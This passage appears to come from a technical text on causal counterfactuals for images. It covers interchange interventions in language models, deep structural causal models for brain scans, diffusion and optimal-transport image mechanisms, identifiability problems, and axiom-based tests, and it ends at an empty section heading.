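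Sutter and colleagues found such features in real language models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. One map seemed to locate the carried digit in two-digit addition. Replacing the carry's value in 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and interventions using the map could reliably produce such changes. But removing the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model could evidently add without the dimensions the map used, though backup components might have compensated for some of the loss.

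### Whether a network contains a variable

A claim that a network contains a variable for the pointer digit is incomplete unless it specifies the layer, the kind of map, the inputs and the swaps. Given these details, interchange intervention accuracy measures how reliably the high-level model predicts the results of those swaps.

A researcher needs further evidence to claim that the network itself uses the variable. The same map should work on kinds of input that were not used to find it, and an equally flexible map should fail on a network with random weights. Removing the variable should also damage the behaviour it is supposed to explain, unless the network has a backup mechanism. None of these tests is conclusive, but the carried digit failed the removal test despite its high swap accuracy.

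Flexible maps pose no problem for counterfactuals about a unit or channel chosen in advance, because switching it off requires no learned map.

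## Counterfactual images from an attribute graph and a generator

To say what a brain scan would have looked like if the patient's brain had been smaller, we need a causal model of how the scan was produced. A scan is stored as pixels, so we might try making each pixel a variable and drawing arrows between pixels that tend to vary together.

Neighbouring pixels look alike mostly because they show the same object. Painting over one doesn't change the next, but an arrow between them would predict that it does. Leaving the object out of the model also makes it a hidden common cause, which could affect any of the roughly 8.4 million pairs of pixels in a 64 by 64 image.

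Most questions also concern the objects in an image and not its pixels, as *Neural Causal Abstractions* notes. The alternative is an attribute graph, a causal graph over named properties such as age or brain volume, together with an image mechanism g that turns the attributes and an exogenous state into an image:

$$x = g(\text{attributes},\, u_x).$$

There are no arrows between pixels. They vary together because g computes all of them from the same attributes and the same u_x.

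The attributes have to be real causes of the image. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) points out that a feature defined by the pixels, such as whether a picture contains a vertical bar, isn't an effect of those pixels, because nobody can change the bar without changing the pixels. Brain volume can cause a scan if it means the brain's actual size, but the recorded figure usually comes from the scan. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) accepts such figures as reasonable proxies for the real volumes.

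### One query on a brain scan

A 60-year-old woman has a brain volume of 1,150 ml. Her ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain, have a volume of 40 ml. What would her scan have looked like if her brain volume had been 1,050 ml?

In the attribute graph, age and sex affect brain volume, and age and brain volume affect the ventricles. Let a be age, s be 1 for men and 0 for women, b be brain volume and v be ventricle volume. With invented coefficients, the equations are

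$$b = 1300 + 120s - 3a + u_b, \qquad v = 40 + 0.7a - 0.04b + u_v, \qquad x = g(a, s, b, v, u_x).$$

1. **Abduct the attribute noise.** Without u_b, the first equation gives 1,120 ml, so u_b is 30. Without u_v, the second gives 36 ml, so u_v is 4.
2. **Abduct the image's exogenous state.** Find a u_x for which g(60, 0, 1150, 40, u_x) is her actual scan.
3. **Set the brain volume.** Replace the equation for b with b = 1,050. Her age and sex stay the same because brain volume doesn't affect them.
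4. **Recompute the ventricles.** The second equation gives 40 + 42 − 42 + 4 = 44 ml.
5. **Render the image.** Compute g(60, 0, 1050, 44, u_x).

This query doesn't use u_b, because the third step discards the equation that contains it. If we instead asked about the same woman at 80, we would need u_b to find her brain volume (1,090 ml) and then her ventricle volume (56.4 ml).

The sign of the coefficient on b determines whether her ventricles grow or shrink. Vishnubhatla and colleagues assume it is negative, because brain tissue and ventricles share a fixed space inside the skull. But in the scans that Pawlowski and colleagues used, people with larger brains tended to have larger ventricles. We could replace the second equation with v = −52 + 0.7a + 0.04b + u_v, which fits this woman equally well and again gives u_v = 4, but then her ventricles would shrink to 36 ml instead of growing to 44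 ml.

Head size may explain the disagreement. A larger head has room for more tissue and more fluid, but within one head, losing tissue leaves more room for fluid. If so, head size is a hidden common cause in this graph, and the model isn't Markovian. A generator could produce a convincing scan for either answer.

The attributes don't describe the pattern of folds on the brain's surface, the depth of the slice, or the scanner and its contrast, so Vishnubhatla and colleagues assign all of these to u_x. If u_x loses the folds, the counterfactual image will have the right volumes but show a different person's brain. If u_x also encodes the original ventricle size, the image may still show the ventricles at 40 ml after we set their volume to 44 ml.

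The contents of u_x therefore depend on the graph. Some later models include the slice position or the type of MRI sequence as an attribute, so u_x no longer has to encode it.

### Deep structural causal models

Nobody can write down g for a brain scan, so Pawlowski and colleagues learn it from data. In a deep structural causal model, the researcher specifies the attribute graph and trains neural networks to serve as the mechanisms. Pawlowski and colleagues assume that the exogenous variables are independent and that the records include every attribute, so they can infer each mechanism's exogenous variable separately.

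For the numerical attributes, they use normalising flows. A normalising flow is an invertible function that turns noise from a simple distribution into data, and here its shape can depend on the parents. For brain volume, a small network takes sex and age and outputs a shift m and a scale k. Leaving aside a fixed rescaling, the mechanism and its inverse are

$$\log b = m(s, a) + k(s, a)\,\varepsilon_b, \qquad \varepsilon_b = \frac{\log b - m(s, a)}{k(s, a)}.$$

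Abduction is exact because it only has to undo the function. The same property makes training straightforward. For a flow y = f(ε; pa), where pa stands for the parents, the probability density of an observation is

$$p(y \mid \mathrm{pa}) = \frac{p(\varepsilon)}{\left|\det \nabla_{\varepsilon} f(\varepsilon; \mathrm{pa})\right|}, \qquad \varepsilon = f^{-1}(y; \mathrm{pa}).$$

The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around ε. If f doubles every distance along a line, it spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density halves. Training adjusts the networks to make the recorded data as probable as possible.

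A flow can also generate images, but each of its steps must then work on as many numbers as the image has pixels, which takes a lot of computation. Pawlowski and colleagues use a variational autoencoder (VAE) for the image instead. It has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short latent state z, and the decoder turns z and the attributes into a predicted brightness μ for each pixel, with a spread σ. The image mechanism is

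$$x = \mu(z, \mathrm{pa}) + \sigma(z, \mathrm{pa})\, r,$$

where r is a residual for each pixel. The exogenous state u_x is the pair (z, r).

The decoder has no exact inverse, since different values of z could have led to the same image. The encoder therefore outputs an approximate distribution, Q(z | x, pa). Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the image:

$$\log p(x \mid \mathrm{pa}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\log p(x \mid z, \mathrm{pa})\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[Q(z \mid x, \mathrm{pa}) \,\|\, P(z)\big].$$

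The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises encodings that stray far from the fixed distribution P(z), which doesn't depend on the attributes.

To compute a counterfactual, we draw a z from Q, calculate the residual that goes with it, and run the decoder with the new attributes pa\*:

$$r = \frac{x - \mu(z, \mathrm{pa})}{\sigma(z, \mathrm{pa})}, \qquad x^* = \mu(z, \mathrm{pa}^*) + \sigma(z, \mathrm{pa}^*)\, r.$$

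Each z needs its own residual, because together they have to reproduce the observed image. In the experiments, σ was constant, which simplifies the result to

$$x^* = x + \big[\mu(z, \mathrm{pa}^*) - \mu(z, \mathrm{pa})\big].$$

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 140, and the decoder predicts 130 with the real attributes and 100 with the new ones. The counterfactual brightness is 140 + (100 − 130) = 110. Decoders of this kind produce blurry images, but the counterfactual keeps the original's fine detail because the method only adds the difference between two blurry predictions to the original image. However, each residual belongs to a fixed pixel position, so if the new attributes should move a fold, its fine detail stays where the fold used to be.

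### A test with known answers

Nobody can observe the true counterfactual for a brain scan, so Pawlowski and colleagues first tested the method on Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose stroke thickness and brightness a program can measure and change. They made thickness t a cause of brightness i:

$$t = 0.5 + \varepsilon_t, \qquad i = 64 + 191\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(0.5\,\varepsilon_i + 2t - 5).$$

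The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so brightness lies between 64 and 255. A digit of average thickness, 2.5, with ε_i = 0 has a brightness of about 160. If its strokes had been thicker by 2, its brightness would have been about 252. The program can draw this counterfactual digit exactly, which provides a correct answer for comparison.

The researchers trained three models and used each to predict how the digits would have looked with strokes thicker by 2. The errors are average differences in brightness per pixel.

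| Model | Arrows in its graph | Error in reconstructing the original | Error in the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | 4.50 | 41.6 |
| Conditional | Thickness and brightness → image | 4.26 | 31.8 |
| Full | The same, plus thickness → brightness | 4.43 | 17.6 |

The independent model returned the digit unchanged. The conditional model thickened the strokes but left them as dim as before. Only the full model made the strokes both thicker and brighter.

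The conditional model reconstructed the originals best and had the best overall fit to the data, with a lower bound on the log-probability of −5,526, against −5,693 for the full model. The full model was better only at predicting brightness from thickness, a small part of the total. Choosing between the two by overall fit would have favored the conditional model, even though its counterfactual error was almost twice as large.

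The full model's advantage came from a graph that the researchers knew to be right because they had written the equations. They could not be sure the graph was right in their second study, which used 13,750 brain scans from UK Biobank, a British health database, each reduced to one middle slice of 64 by 64 pixels. When they raised a person's age in the model, the brain shrank and the ventricles grew slightly, while the folds looked much the same. These results are plausible, but Pawlowski and colleagues had no true counterfactual scans to check them against. They suggest that a second scan of the same person years later could approximate the true counterfactual for age.

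### Later image mechanisms

Most later methods keep the attribute graph and change the image mechanism, which also changes what u_x is.

| Image mechanism | Exogenous state of the image |
|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder (2020) | One short latent state and a residual per pixel |
| Diffusion model inverted without attributes (2022) | A noise map the size of the image |
| Hierarchical autoencoder (2023) | Many layers of latent states and a residual per pixel |
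| Diffusion model with an encoder (2025) | A noise map, a short code and a series of guidance tokens |
| Optimal-transport flow (2025) | A noise map the size of the image |
| Frozen text-to-image model with an adapter (2026) | A noise map, found with the real attributes as input |
| Flow on compressed images (2026) | A noise map the size of the compressed image |

One short latent state can't hold much of a detailed scan. In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) used a hierarchical autoencoder, whose decoder has many layers, each with its own latent state. It produced sharp brain scans of 192 by 192 pixels. They also explain why the 2020 model preserved the original images so well despite its small size. With σ close to zero, a VAE behaves almost like a normalising flow, and its encoder nearly inverts its decoder.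 The small σ also made the images that the model generated from scratch look poor.

The generator has two versions. In the first, the latent states don't depend on the attributes, so they are exogenous and belong to u_x along with the residual. In the second, they do depend on the attributes, so they are intermediate variables, as the ventricles are between age and the image. In this second version, abduction recovers the random draw behind each latent state, and prediction uses the same draws to compute new latent states for the new attributes. This makes it possible to separate an attribute's direct effect on the image from its effect through the latent states. When both effects were included, the images followed the requested change more closely but were more likely to lose the identity of the original.

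Both versions face a problem that De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues call ignored counterfactual conditioning. If z already records the size of the ventricles, the decoder can get the size from z instead of from the attribute, so changing the attribute has little effect. This can happen even when the model generates new images with the right attributes. Their remedy is a second round of training, in which other networks predict the attributes from the counterfactual image and the decoder is trained to make those predictions match the requested values. When they intervened on ventricle volume, this training reduced the average error in that volume from about 3.9 to 1.8 ml. *Positional Segmentor-Guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Spatially Localized Image Synthesis* (2026) describes a variant in which a network that outlines anatomical structures guides the second round.

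A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at each step until an image appears. A deterministic version called DDIM can also run these steps approximately backwards, from an image to a noise map. Sanchez and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, used this backward run as abduction. They then ran the model forwards to make the counterfactual, using a separate classifier to steer each step towards the new attribute. Their experiments covered only graphs with two variables, an attribute and the image.

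Their backward run didn't use the attribute, so the noise map had to account for the whole image, including the feature they wanted to change. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, give the model the real attributes during the backward run and the new ones during the forward run. This is closer to Pearl's procedure, which infers u_x from the image and its parents together. They also add an encoder's code z, which stays fixed through all the steps and helps preserve high-level features such as the shape of a face.

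Diffusion models often respond weakly to attributes, so Rasal and colleagues amplify the response with a technique called guidance. At each step, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the attributes (e₁) and once without (e₀), and uses

$$e_0 + \omega\,(e_1 - e_0).$$

If e₀ is 0.2 and e₁ is 0.3, a guidance strength ω of 1 gives 0.3 and a strength of 3 gives 0.5. Pearl's procedure requires the image mechanism to be the same in abduction and prediction. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) departs from this by treating the form of guidance as a choice that affects only the prediction step. With ω above 1, the forward run no longer retraces the backward one, and the image can change even when the attributes don't. Rasal and colleagues reduce these unwanted changes by adjusting the input that stands for "no attributes" at every step, separately for each image. They count these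 adjusted inputs, the guidance tokens, as part of the exogenous state.

Their experiments on photographs of faces also show that a graph with too few attributes can cause unintended changes. Making a person smile sometimes removed their hair or glasses, because these features were correlated with smiling in the data. The researchers reduced the problem by adding four attributes to the graph, including baldness and wearing a hat, and holding them fixed.

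In their 2025 paper on identifiability, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues return to flows that work directly on pixels. A network learns a velocity for each point between noise and image, and following the velocities backwards from an image gives its noise map. They train the flow to turn noise into images while minimizing the squared distance between them. Under further conditions, this extends the rank-preserving rule for single numbers to whole images.

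**Adapters on frozen models.** Training an image generator from scratch takes a lot of data, and companies have already trained large ones to produce pictures from text. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) uses one of these, Stable Diffusion, without changing its weights. The attribute equations have additive noise, like those in our brain example. Each attribute has a placeholder word in the prompt, and the word's numerical representation changes with the attribute's value. A smaller trainable copy of part of the network feeds corrections into the frozen model. Abduction runs the combined system backwards with the real attributes, and the resulting noise map serves as u_x.

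Because the equations are separate from the generator, a researcher can replace the attribute graph without retraining the frozen model. *Causal-Adapter* tested this on drawings of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. When the light was moved, the error in shadow length was 0.235 without a graph, 0.104 with a wrong graph and 0.051 with the right one. Supplying the true shadow values lowered the error only to 0.036, so the learned equations caused a fairly small part of the remaining error.

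*Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) also does without fitted equations. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, uses the causal graph to generate new values for everything the changed attribute affects. Stable Diffusion then edits the picture, starting from the noise obtained by inverting it. This is useful when there is no data for fitting equations. But the method has no explicit counterpart to u_v, the 4 ml by which our patient's ventricles exceeded the prediction, so it may substitute a typical value for hers.

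General-purpose generators also fit medical images poorly. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, start with a generator trained on one hospital dataset and adapt it to another. An encoder first compresses each X-ray, and a flow maps the compressed version to noise, which serves as u_x. When adapted with 5% of the new dataset, the model could switch an X-ray between front and back views 99% of the time, compared with 68% for a model trained from scratch on the same images. Later steps cannot recover any detail that the encoder discards.

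Xing and colleagues also show how much an attribute graph can affect a counterfactual image. Patients with a lot of fluid around the lungs are less mobile, so staff more often X-ray them from the front while they lie down than from behind while they stand. If the graph includes an arrow from fluid to view, removing the fluid can also change the view, because a healthier patient might have been able to stand. A doctor who wants to see only what the fluid does to the lungs would have to hold the view fixed.

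Vishnubhatla and colleagues distinguish abduction in a stated causal model from inversion, which finds any state from which a generator reproduces the image. The two coincide when researchers train the generator as that model's image mechanism. Running a frozen text-to-image model backwards is only inversion. They have also built a method that skips inversion and moves the original image directly towards the new attributes, without recovering a noise term u_x.

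## Recovering the hidden part of an image

A counterfactual scan should show the same person, so abduction has to recover every detail of the original that the attributes don't capture. For a single number, such as brain volume, we can often do this by assuming that an intervention doesn't change how people rank. But a scan of 192 by 192 pixels is 36,864 numbers, and one scan can be brighter than another in some places and darker in others, so scans have no single ranking to preserve.

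### Rotating the noise

An "image" of two numbers is enough to show the problem. Let the attribute a be 0 or 1, and let U be two independent exogenous numbers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Compare two mechanisms:

$$\text{plain: } x = (5a, 0) + U, \qquad \text{rotated: } x = (5a, 0) + R_a U.$$

R₀ leaves U as it is, and R₁ turns it anticlockwise by 90 degrees, so that (2, 0) becomes (0, 2). U's distribution is the same in every direction, so turning U doesn't change it. Both mechanisms therefore produce images with the same spread, centred on (0, 0) when a is 0 and on (5, 0) when a is 1. Both are one-to-one, and in both U is independent of a. We could not distinguish the two mechanisms even by running an experiment that set a.

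Suppose a = 0 and x = (2, 0), so U is (2, 0) under both mechanisms. Had a been 1, the image would have been (7, 0) under the plain mechanism and (5, 2) under the rotated one. If the first number measured the depth of a brain's folds and the second the contrast of the scan, the rotated mechanism would turn unusually deep folds into unusually high contrast.

With a single number, the only smooth one-to-one alternative to keeping the order is reversing it, so fixing a direction was enough. With two or more numbers, there are infinitely many alternatives. *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (Braun, Daoud and Peña, 2026) proves that if the outcomes have a smooth density that is positive everywhere, and researchers have no other information about U, models that fit the data perfectly can put the counterfactual at any point.

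The two mechanisms would agree only if a single relabelling of U worked for every value of a. No such relabelling exists here, because the amount of turning depends on a. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) finds the same requirement in several recent lines of work.

More accurate numerical methods don't solve this problem. When DDIM runs a diffusion model backwards, it assumes that the model's noise estimate stays constant during each step. That is only approximately true, so small errors build up. *The Causal Round Trip* (Wu, Wang and Li, 2025) uses a sampler whose backward run exactly undoes its forward run, which removes these errors.

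They also state that a model gives exact counterfactuals when its recovered state is independent of the attributes and reproduces every image, provided that the true mechanism is invertible and its noise is independent of the attributes. The rotation is a counterexample, because if the rotated mechanism is true and a researcher fits the plain one, the recovered state meets both conditions but the model gives (7, 0) instead of (5, 2). The two-dimensional proof by Wu and colleagues assumes noise without rotational symmetry, but diffusion models normally use Gaussian noise, which is rotationally symmetric.

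Autoencoders also have their own problem, because several latent states can explain the same image. In *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) add that a latent state may not have the independence or distribution that an exogenous variable should have. They conclude that true abduction is impossible for deep models in the general case.

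### Abduction and inversion

Abduction recovers the exogenous variables of a stated causal model. Inversion only looks for a state z from which a generator G(z, c) reproduces the image, where c is a condition such as a prompt. Vishnubhatla and colleagues point out that abduction has whatever guarantees follow from the model's assumptions, while inversion is a numerical procedure with no guarantees of its own.

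We can see the difference by using the plain mechanism as a generator, G(z, c) = (5c, 0) + z. If an image with a = 1 is (7, 0), abduction gives U = (2, 0), so the image would have been (2, 0) had a been 0. But z = (7, 0) with c = 0 also reproduces the image, so it counts as an inversion. Generating the image for a = 0 from this z gives (7, 0) again, because z already includes the effect of the attribute.

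If researchers train the generator as the causal model's image mechanism, inverting it with the person's real attributes solves the model's image equation for u_x, the hidden part of the image. Inversion is then the same as abduction, the first of Pearl's three steps.

A frozen text-to-image generator breaks this link because it learned from captions, not from the variables in the attribute graph. A prompt can describe large ventricles but can't reliably specify a volume of 44 ml, so z also has to hold whatever the prompt leaves out. *Causal-Adapter* reports that existing text-to-image methods ignore continuous attributes, which makes fine adjustments infeasible.

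*Causal-Adapter* calls its own backward run abduction. This is defensible because its trainable part takes the attributes as inputs, so we could define the combined network as the image mechanism. Vishnubhatla and colleagues instead group it with the frozen generators, whose recovered states have no guarantee, and treat the value of inversion as an empirical question.

A generator's counterfactuals can be wrong even when the generator is the stated mechanism. The plain and rotated mechanisms are both stated models, and abduction is exact in each, but they give different counterfactuals for the image.

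### Identification by optimal transport

To get a single answer, we need a rule that selects one mechanism from all those that fit the data. In their 2025 paper on identifiability, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use optimal transport, which selects the mechanism T that turns noise into images while moving it as little as possible. The cost is the average squared distance between each noise point and its image:

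$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert T(U; \mathrm{pa}) - U \rVert^2,$$

where pa stands for the attributes. When a = 1, the plain mechanism moves every point 5 to the right, at a cost of 25. The rotated mechanism also swings each point around, which adds 4 on average, for a total of 29. Optimal transport therefore selects the plain mechanism.

In the dynamic version, the points move gradually from noise to image, and training adjusts their velocities to minimize the average squared speed. The best paths are straight lines that lead to the same images.

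This generalises monotonicity because, by a theorem of Yann Brenier, there is exactly one least-cost map under fairly general conditions, and it is the gradient of a convex function. A convex function of one number is shaped like a bowl. Its slope rises from left to right, so the map that sends each point to the slope there keeps points in order. The gradient extends the idea of slope to higher dimensions.

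The identifiability theorem by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues makes these assumptions about an image of d numbers:

- The exogenous state also has d numbers, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in each, and is independent of the attributes.
- For each setting of the attributes, the possible images fill a bounded convex region, with a smooth density that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere in it.
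- The image mechanism is the least-cost map for squared distance.

The map T\* from an original image to its counterfactual is then unique. The theorem also states that, for any two different images x₁ and x₂,

$$\big(T^*(x_1) - T^*(x_2)\big) \cdot (x_1 - x_2) > 0.$$

The difference between two counterfactuals therefore points less than 90 degrees away from the difference between the originals.

The proof establishes the inequality only for a modified measure of angle that varies from image to image. According to the paper, the ordinary version needs a further condition, for example that applying the local stretching from abduction and from prediction in either order gives the same result. The uniqueness result doesn't need this condition, because the least-cost map is already unique. The inequality could not identify the mechanism by itself, since a mechanism that turned the noise by 60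 degrees would also satisfy it.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on the ellipse task, in which a model predicts the rest of an ellipse from one point. They chose that point's angle at random, so that it no longer shared a cause with the ellipse's hidden lengths. They could calculate every true counterfactual.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Earlier one-to-one model | 607% |
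| Ordinary flow | 2.30% |
| Transport flow, several angles in each batch | 47.0% |
| Transport flow, one angle in each batch | 0.76% |

The 47% error came from how training approximates optimal transport. An algorithm pairs a batch of noise points with a batch of images so that the total distance is small. If the batch mixes several angles, the algorithm tends to pair each noise point with an image from whichever angle has images nearby. The noise then contains information about the angle, which breaks the independence assumption. Pairing noise only with images that share the same attributes avoids this.

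The 0.76% result shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but the task is well suited to it. The true mechanism multiplies each hidden length by a positive factor that depends on the angle, and this scaling is itself an optimal transport map from the hidden lengths. The ordinary flow also did well, although the theorem doesn't cover it, perhaps because the true mechanism is so simple. If the true mechanism had rotated the noise, optimal transport would have selected the wrong mechanism.

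The researchers also applied the method to chest X-rays of 192 by 192 pixels, whose true counterfactuals are unknown. The transport flow followed requested changes of race more closely than an ordinary flow did, but followed requested changes of disease less closely. The researchers suggest two explanations, hidden common causes and a poor approximation of optimal transport. The second is plausible because each batch contained only 64 images.

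### A claim about the world or a convention

The theorem's assumptions are hard for images to satisfy. In a convex region, the average of any two possible images is also possible, but averaging two brain scans pixel by pixel usually gives something like a double exposure. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues say that the conditions may not hold exactly and are often stronger than necessary.

The mechanism also has to be one-to-one, so an image must determine its entire exogenous state. A photograph of a parked car doesn't show the road behind it, so abduction should return a range of possible roads, but a one-to-one mechanism returns only one.

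The most important assumption is that the true mechanism is a least-cost map. There is no obvious physical reason why ageing or a change of light should follow this rule, and other rules fit the data equally well. One alternative ranks the first number in the image, then ranks the second among cases with the same first number, and so on. This also gives a unique answer, but one that depends on which number comes first.

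For example, suppose an image is two normally distributed numbers with mean 0. When a = 0, they are independent, with variances of 4 and 1. When a = 1, both have variance 5 and their covariance is 4. We observe a = 0 and x = (2, 0), and ask what the image would have been if a had been 1. All four mechanisms in this table fit the data exactly.

| Rule for selecting the mechanism | Counterfactual image |
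|---|---|
| Least cost, from noise with variances 1 and 1 | (2.0, 1.0) |
| Least cost, from noise with variances 4 and 1 | (2.1, 1.3) |
| Rank the first number, then the second | (2.2, 1.8) |
| Rank the second number, then the first | (1.3, 0.0) |

The first two rows differ only in the noise distribution. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues treat this choice as essentially arbitrary and use uniform noise. Braun and colleagues show that the choice matters. Following one least-cost map with another generally doesn't give a least-cost map, so we can't switch between noise distributions without changing the answer. The uniqueness theorem therefore holds only for a fixed noise distribution.

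Data can sometimes rule out a mechanism. Braun and colleagues do this with covariates, meaning recorded variables that are related to the hidden state and affect the outcome only through it. In the rotation example, suppose we could record whether the first number in U is positive. When a = 1, cases with a positive number would lie to the right of (5, 0) under the plain mechanism and above it under the rotated one. In a simulation with two numbers, dividing the cases into two groups by a noisy covariate left two possible counterfactuals, and dividing them into four left one.

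They then tested three rules, optimal transport and ranking in either order, on an HIV trial with 1,054 patients. The outcome was two immune-cell counts after treatment, and the covariates were the same counts before treatment. The test did not reject any of the three rules. It decisively rejected a mechanism that flipped one of the hidden numbers and rotations of 30 degrees or more, but it could not detect rotations of 10 degrees or less. The three rules differed from one another by less than 7 degrees in the part the test can detect.

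The same approach would be much harder with images. The condition Braun and colleagues use to guarantee a unique answer requires d + 1 sufficiently different groups, which is 3 for two cell counts and 36,865 for a chest X-ray. The test also assumes that the covariates act only through the hidden state, and passing it does not verify this. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) argues that the counterfactual assumptions researchers add to a causal graph are never falsifiable, because nobody can observe the same individual under both conditions.

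For most image datasets, then, optimal transport is better understood as a convention than as a finding about how the images arose. It is still useful because its answers are definite and don't depend on an arbitrary order of the pixels. But a doctor can use it to learn what a particular patient's scan would have looked like only if the true mechanism follows the same convention.

### Scanners, ages and other assumptions

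If the attribute graph is wrong, even a perfect image mechanism will render the wrong attributes, such as ventricles of 36 ml instead of 44 ml.

Vishnubhatla and colleagues also assume that we can read the attributes from any image. Errors in reading them carry through to the counterfactual. If software had measured our patient's ventricles as 43 ml instead of 40 ml, her u_v would have been 7 instead of 4, and the counterfactual volume 47 ml instead of 44 ml. Their example graph includes a genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, and it is not clear that anyone could read that from a scan.

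Hidden common causes can make an edit wrong even when the graph is right about the recorded attributes and every measurement is accurate. Suppose a dataset combines two studies. Study A recruited mostly 60-year-olds, and brain tissue has an average brightness of 100 on its scanner. Study B recruited mostly 80-year-olds, and the average on its scanner is 120. On each scanner, brightness has a standard deviation of 2 across people and does not depend on age. In the combined data, 90% of the 60-year-olds come from study A and 90% of the 80-year-olds from study B.

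A 60-year-old woman in study A has a brain scan with a brightness of 100. If she were scanned on the same scanner at age 80, the brightness would still be 100. But if the records omit the study and the scanner, a model can only compare her with everyone of the same age. Her scan is brighter than those of 45% of the 60-year-olds, and a scan with the same rank among the 80-year-olds has a brightness of about 119. The model would therefore brighten her scan by 19, making it look as if it came from the other scanner, and someone might conclude that ageing brightens the brain.

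For a single number, optimal transport is the same as keeping ranks, so it leads to the same mistake. The theorem requires u_x to be independent of the attributes. When the graph leaves out the scanner, the scanner becomes part of u_x, and because the scanner is related to age here, u_x is not independent. More scans from the same two studies would only narrow the model's estimate around 119.

If the records include the scanner, adding it to the graph solves the problem. The woman's brightness is average for 60-year-olds on her scanner, so the model gives her the average for 80-year-olds on the same scanner, which is 100. Monteiro and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to resample the training data so that the attributes become independent. In this example, with equal numbers of people at each age, training would use each scan of an 80-year-old from study A nine times as often as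 each one from study B. Resampling requires scans of every combination of attributes, so it would fail if study A had recruited no 80-year-olds.

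## Testing counterfactual images without the true answer

Nobody can scan a 60-year-old woman as she would be today if she were 80, so researchers usually can't compare a counterfactual image with the true one. But they can check whether a method obeys laws that hold in every structural causal model. These checks can show that a method is wrong, but not that it is right.

### Three laws

Galles and Pearl (1997) stated three properties of counterfactuals in *Axioms of causal relevance*. Y_x(u) is the value Y would have if X were set to x and the exogenous variables were u.

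| Law | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | If W_x(u) = w, then Y_xw(u) = Y_x(u) | Setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else |
| Effectiveness | X_xw(u) = x | A variable that we set to x has the value x, whatever else we set |
| Reversibility | If Y_xw(u) = y and W_xy(u) = w, then Y_x(u) = y | If setting W to w gives Y = y, and setting Y to y gives W = w, then Y is y without either intervention |

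In our running case, Z would have been 5 and Y would have been 9 if X had been 2. Composition requires that Y would also have been 9 if we had set X to 2 and Z to 5.

Reversibility matters for systems with feedback. Galles and Pearl give the example of two players who each copy the other's last move. Making either one cooperate makes the other cooperate, yet without any intervention both might keep defecting. Reversibility fails here because the description leaves out the players' previous moves.

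In a model without cycles, reversibility follows from composition because at most one of W and Y can affect the other. If W doesn't affect Y, setting W doesn't change Y. If Y doesn't affect W, then W is already w before we set it, and composition gives the result.

In a 1998 paper, *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals*, the same researchers showed that composition and effectiveness are complete for models without feedback, meaning that every other general law follows from them. Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, pointed out that their proof assumed a known causal order, and extended the result to models where the order is unknown and to models with feedback. His version adds some basic rules, such as that a variable has only one value at a time. Researchers therefore have no other independent general law to test, and any further test has to come from knowledge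 of the particular system.

### From laws to measurements

Monteiro and colleagues turned the laws into three measurements. Let f(x, pa, pa\*) be the image a method produces from an original image x when the attributes change from pa to pa\*.

- **Composition:** request no change, and measure the distance between x and f(x, pa, pa). Repeating this several times makes small errors easier to see.
- **Effectiveness:** change one attribute, and use a classifier or a measuring program to check whether the new image has the requested value.
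- **Reversibility:** make a change, undo it, and measure the distance between the result and x.

The third measurement requires more than the law does. If the image mechanism is invertible, abduction recovers the same exogenous state from the counterfactual as from the original, so undoing the change must restore x. But if we add a hat to a photograph and then remove it, a correct method could return a different hairstyle, because the hat hid the hair. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou et al., 2024) omits this measurement for a similar reason.

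Monteiro and colleagues tested the measurements on coloured handwritten digits. They included two methods that they knew to be bad, one that copied the input and one that ignored it and drew a new digit with the requested attributes. The distances in the table are average differences in pixel intensity.

| Method | Distance after no change | Correct digit after a change of digit | Distance after a change and its reversal |
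|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | 0 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Ignore the input | 19.0 | 97.1% | 19.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 6.0 | 98.7% | 7.7 |
| Generative adversarial network | 4.9 | 94.3% | 9.2 |

A model that copies its input gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility, and one that ignores its input gets a high score for effectiveness. After ten rounds of requesting no change, the autoencoder's distance rose from 6.0 to 17.4, almost as high as for a model that ignores its input.

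A program could pass the composition and effectiveness tests by copying the input when the attributes stay the same and drawing a new image otherwise. It would fail the reversibility test, because the new image contains no information about the original.

A method can also pass all three tests and still be wrong. In our two-number example, a researcher who fits the plain mechanism when the rotated one is true gets the wrong counterfactual. The method still returns the original exactly when no change is requested, or when a change is made and then undone. Across many cases, the edited images also have exactly the right distribution for the new attribute. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that these scores "alone do not imply identification".

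### Conflicting scores

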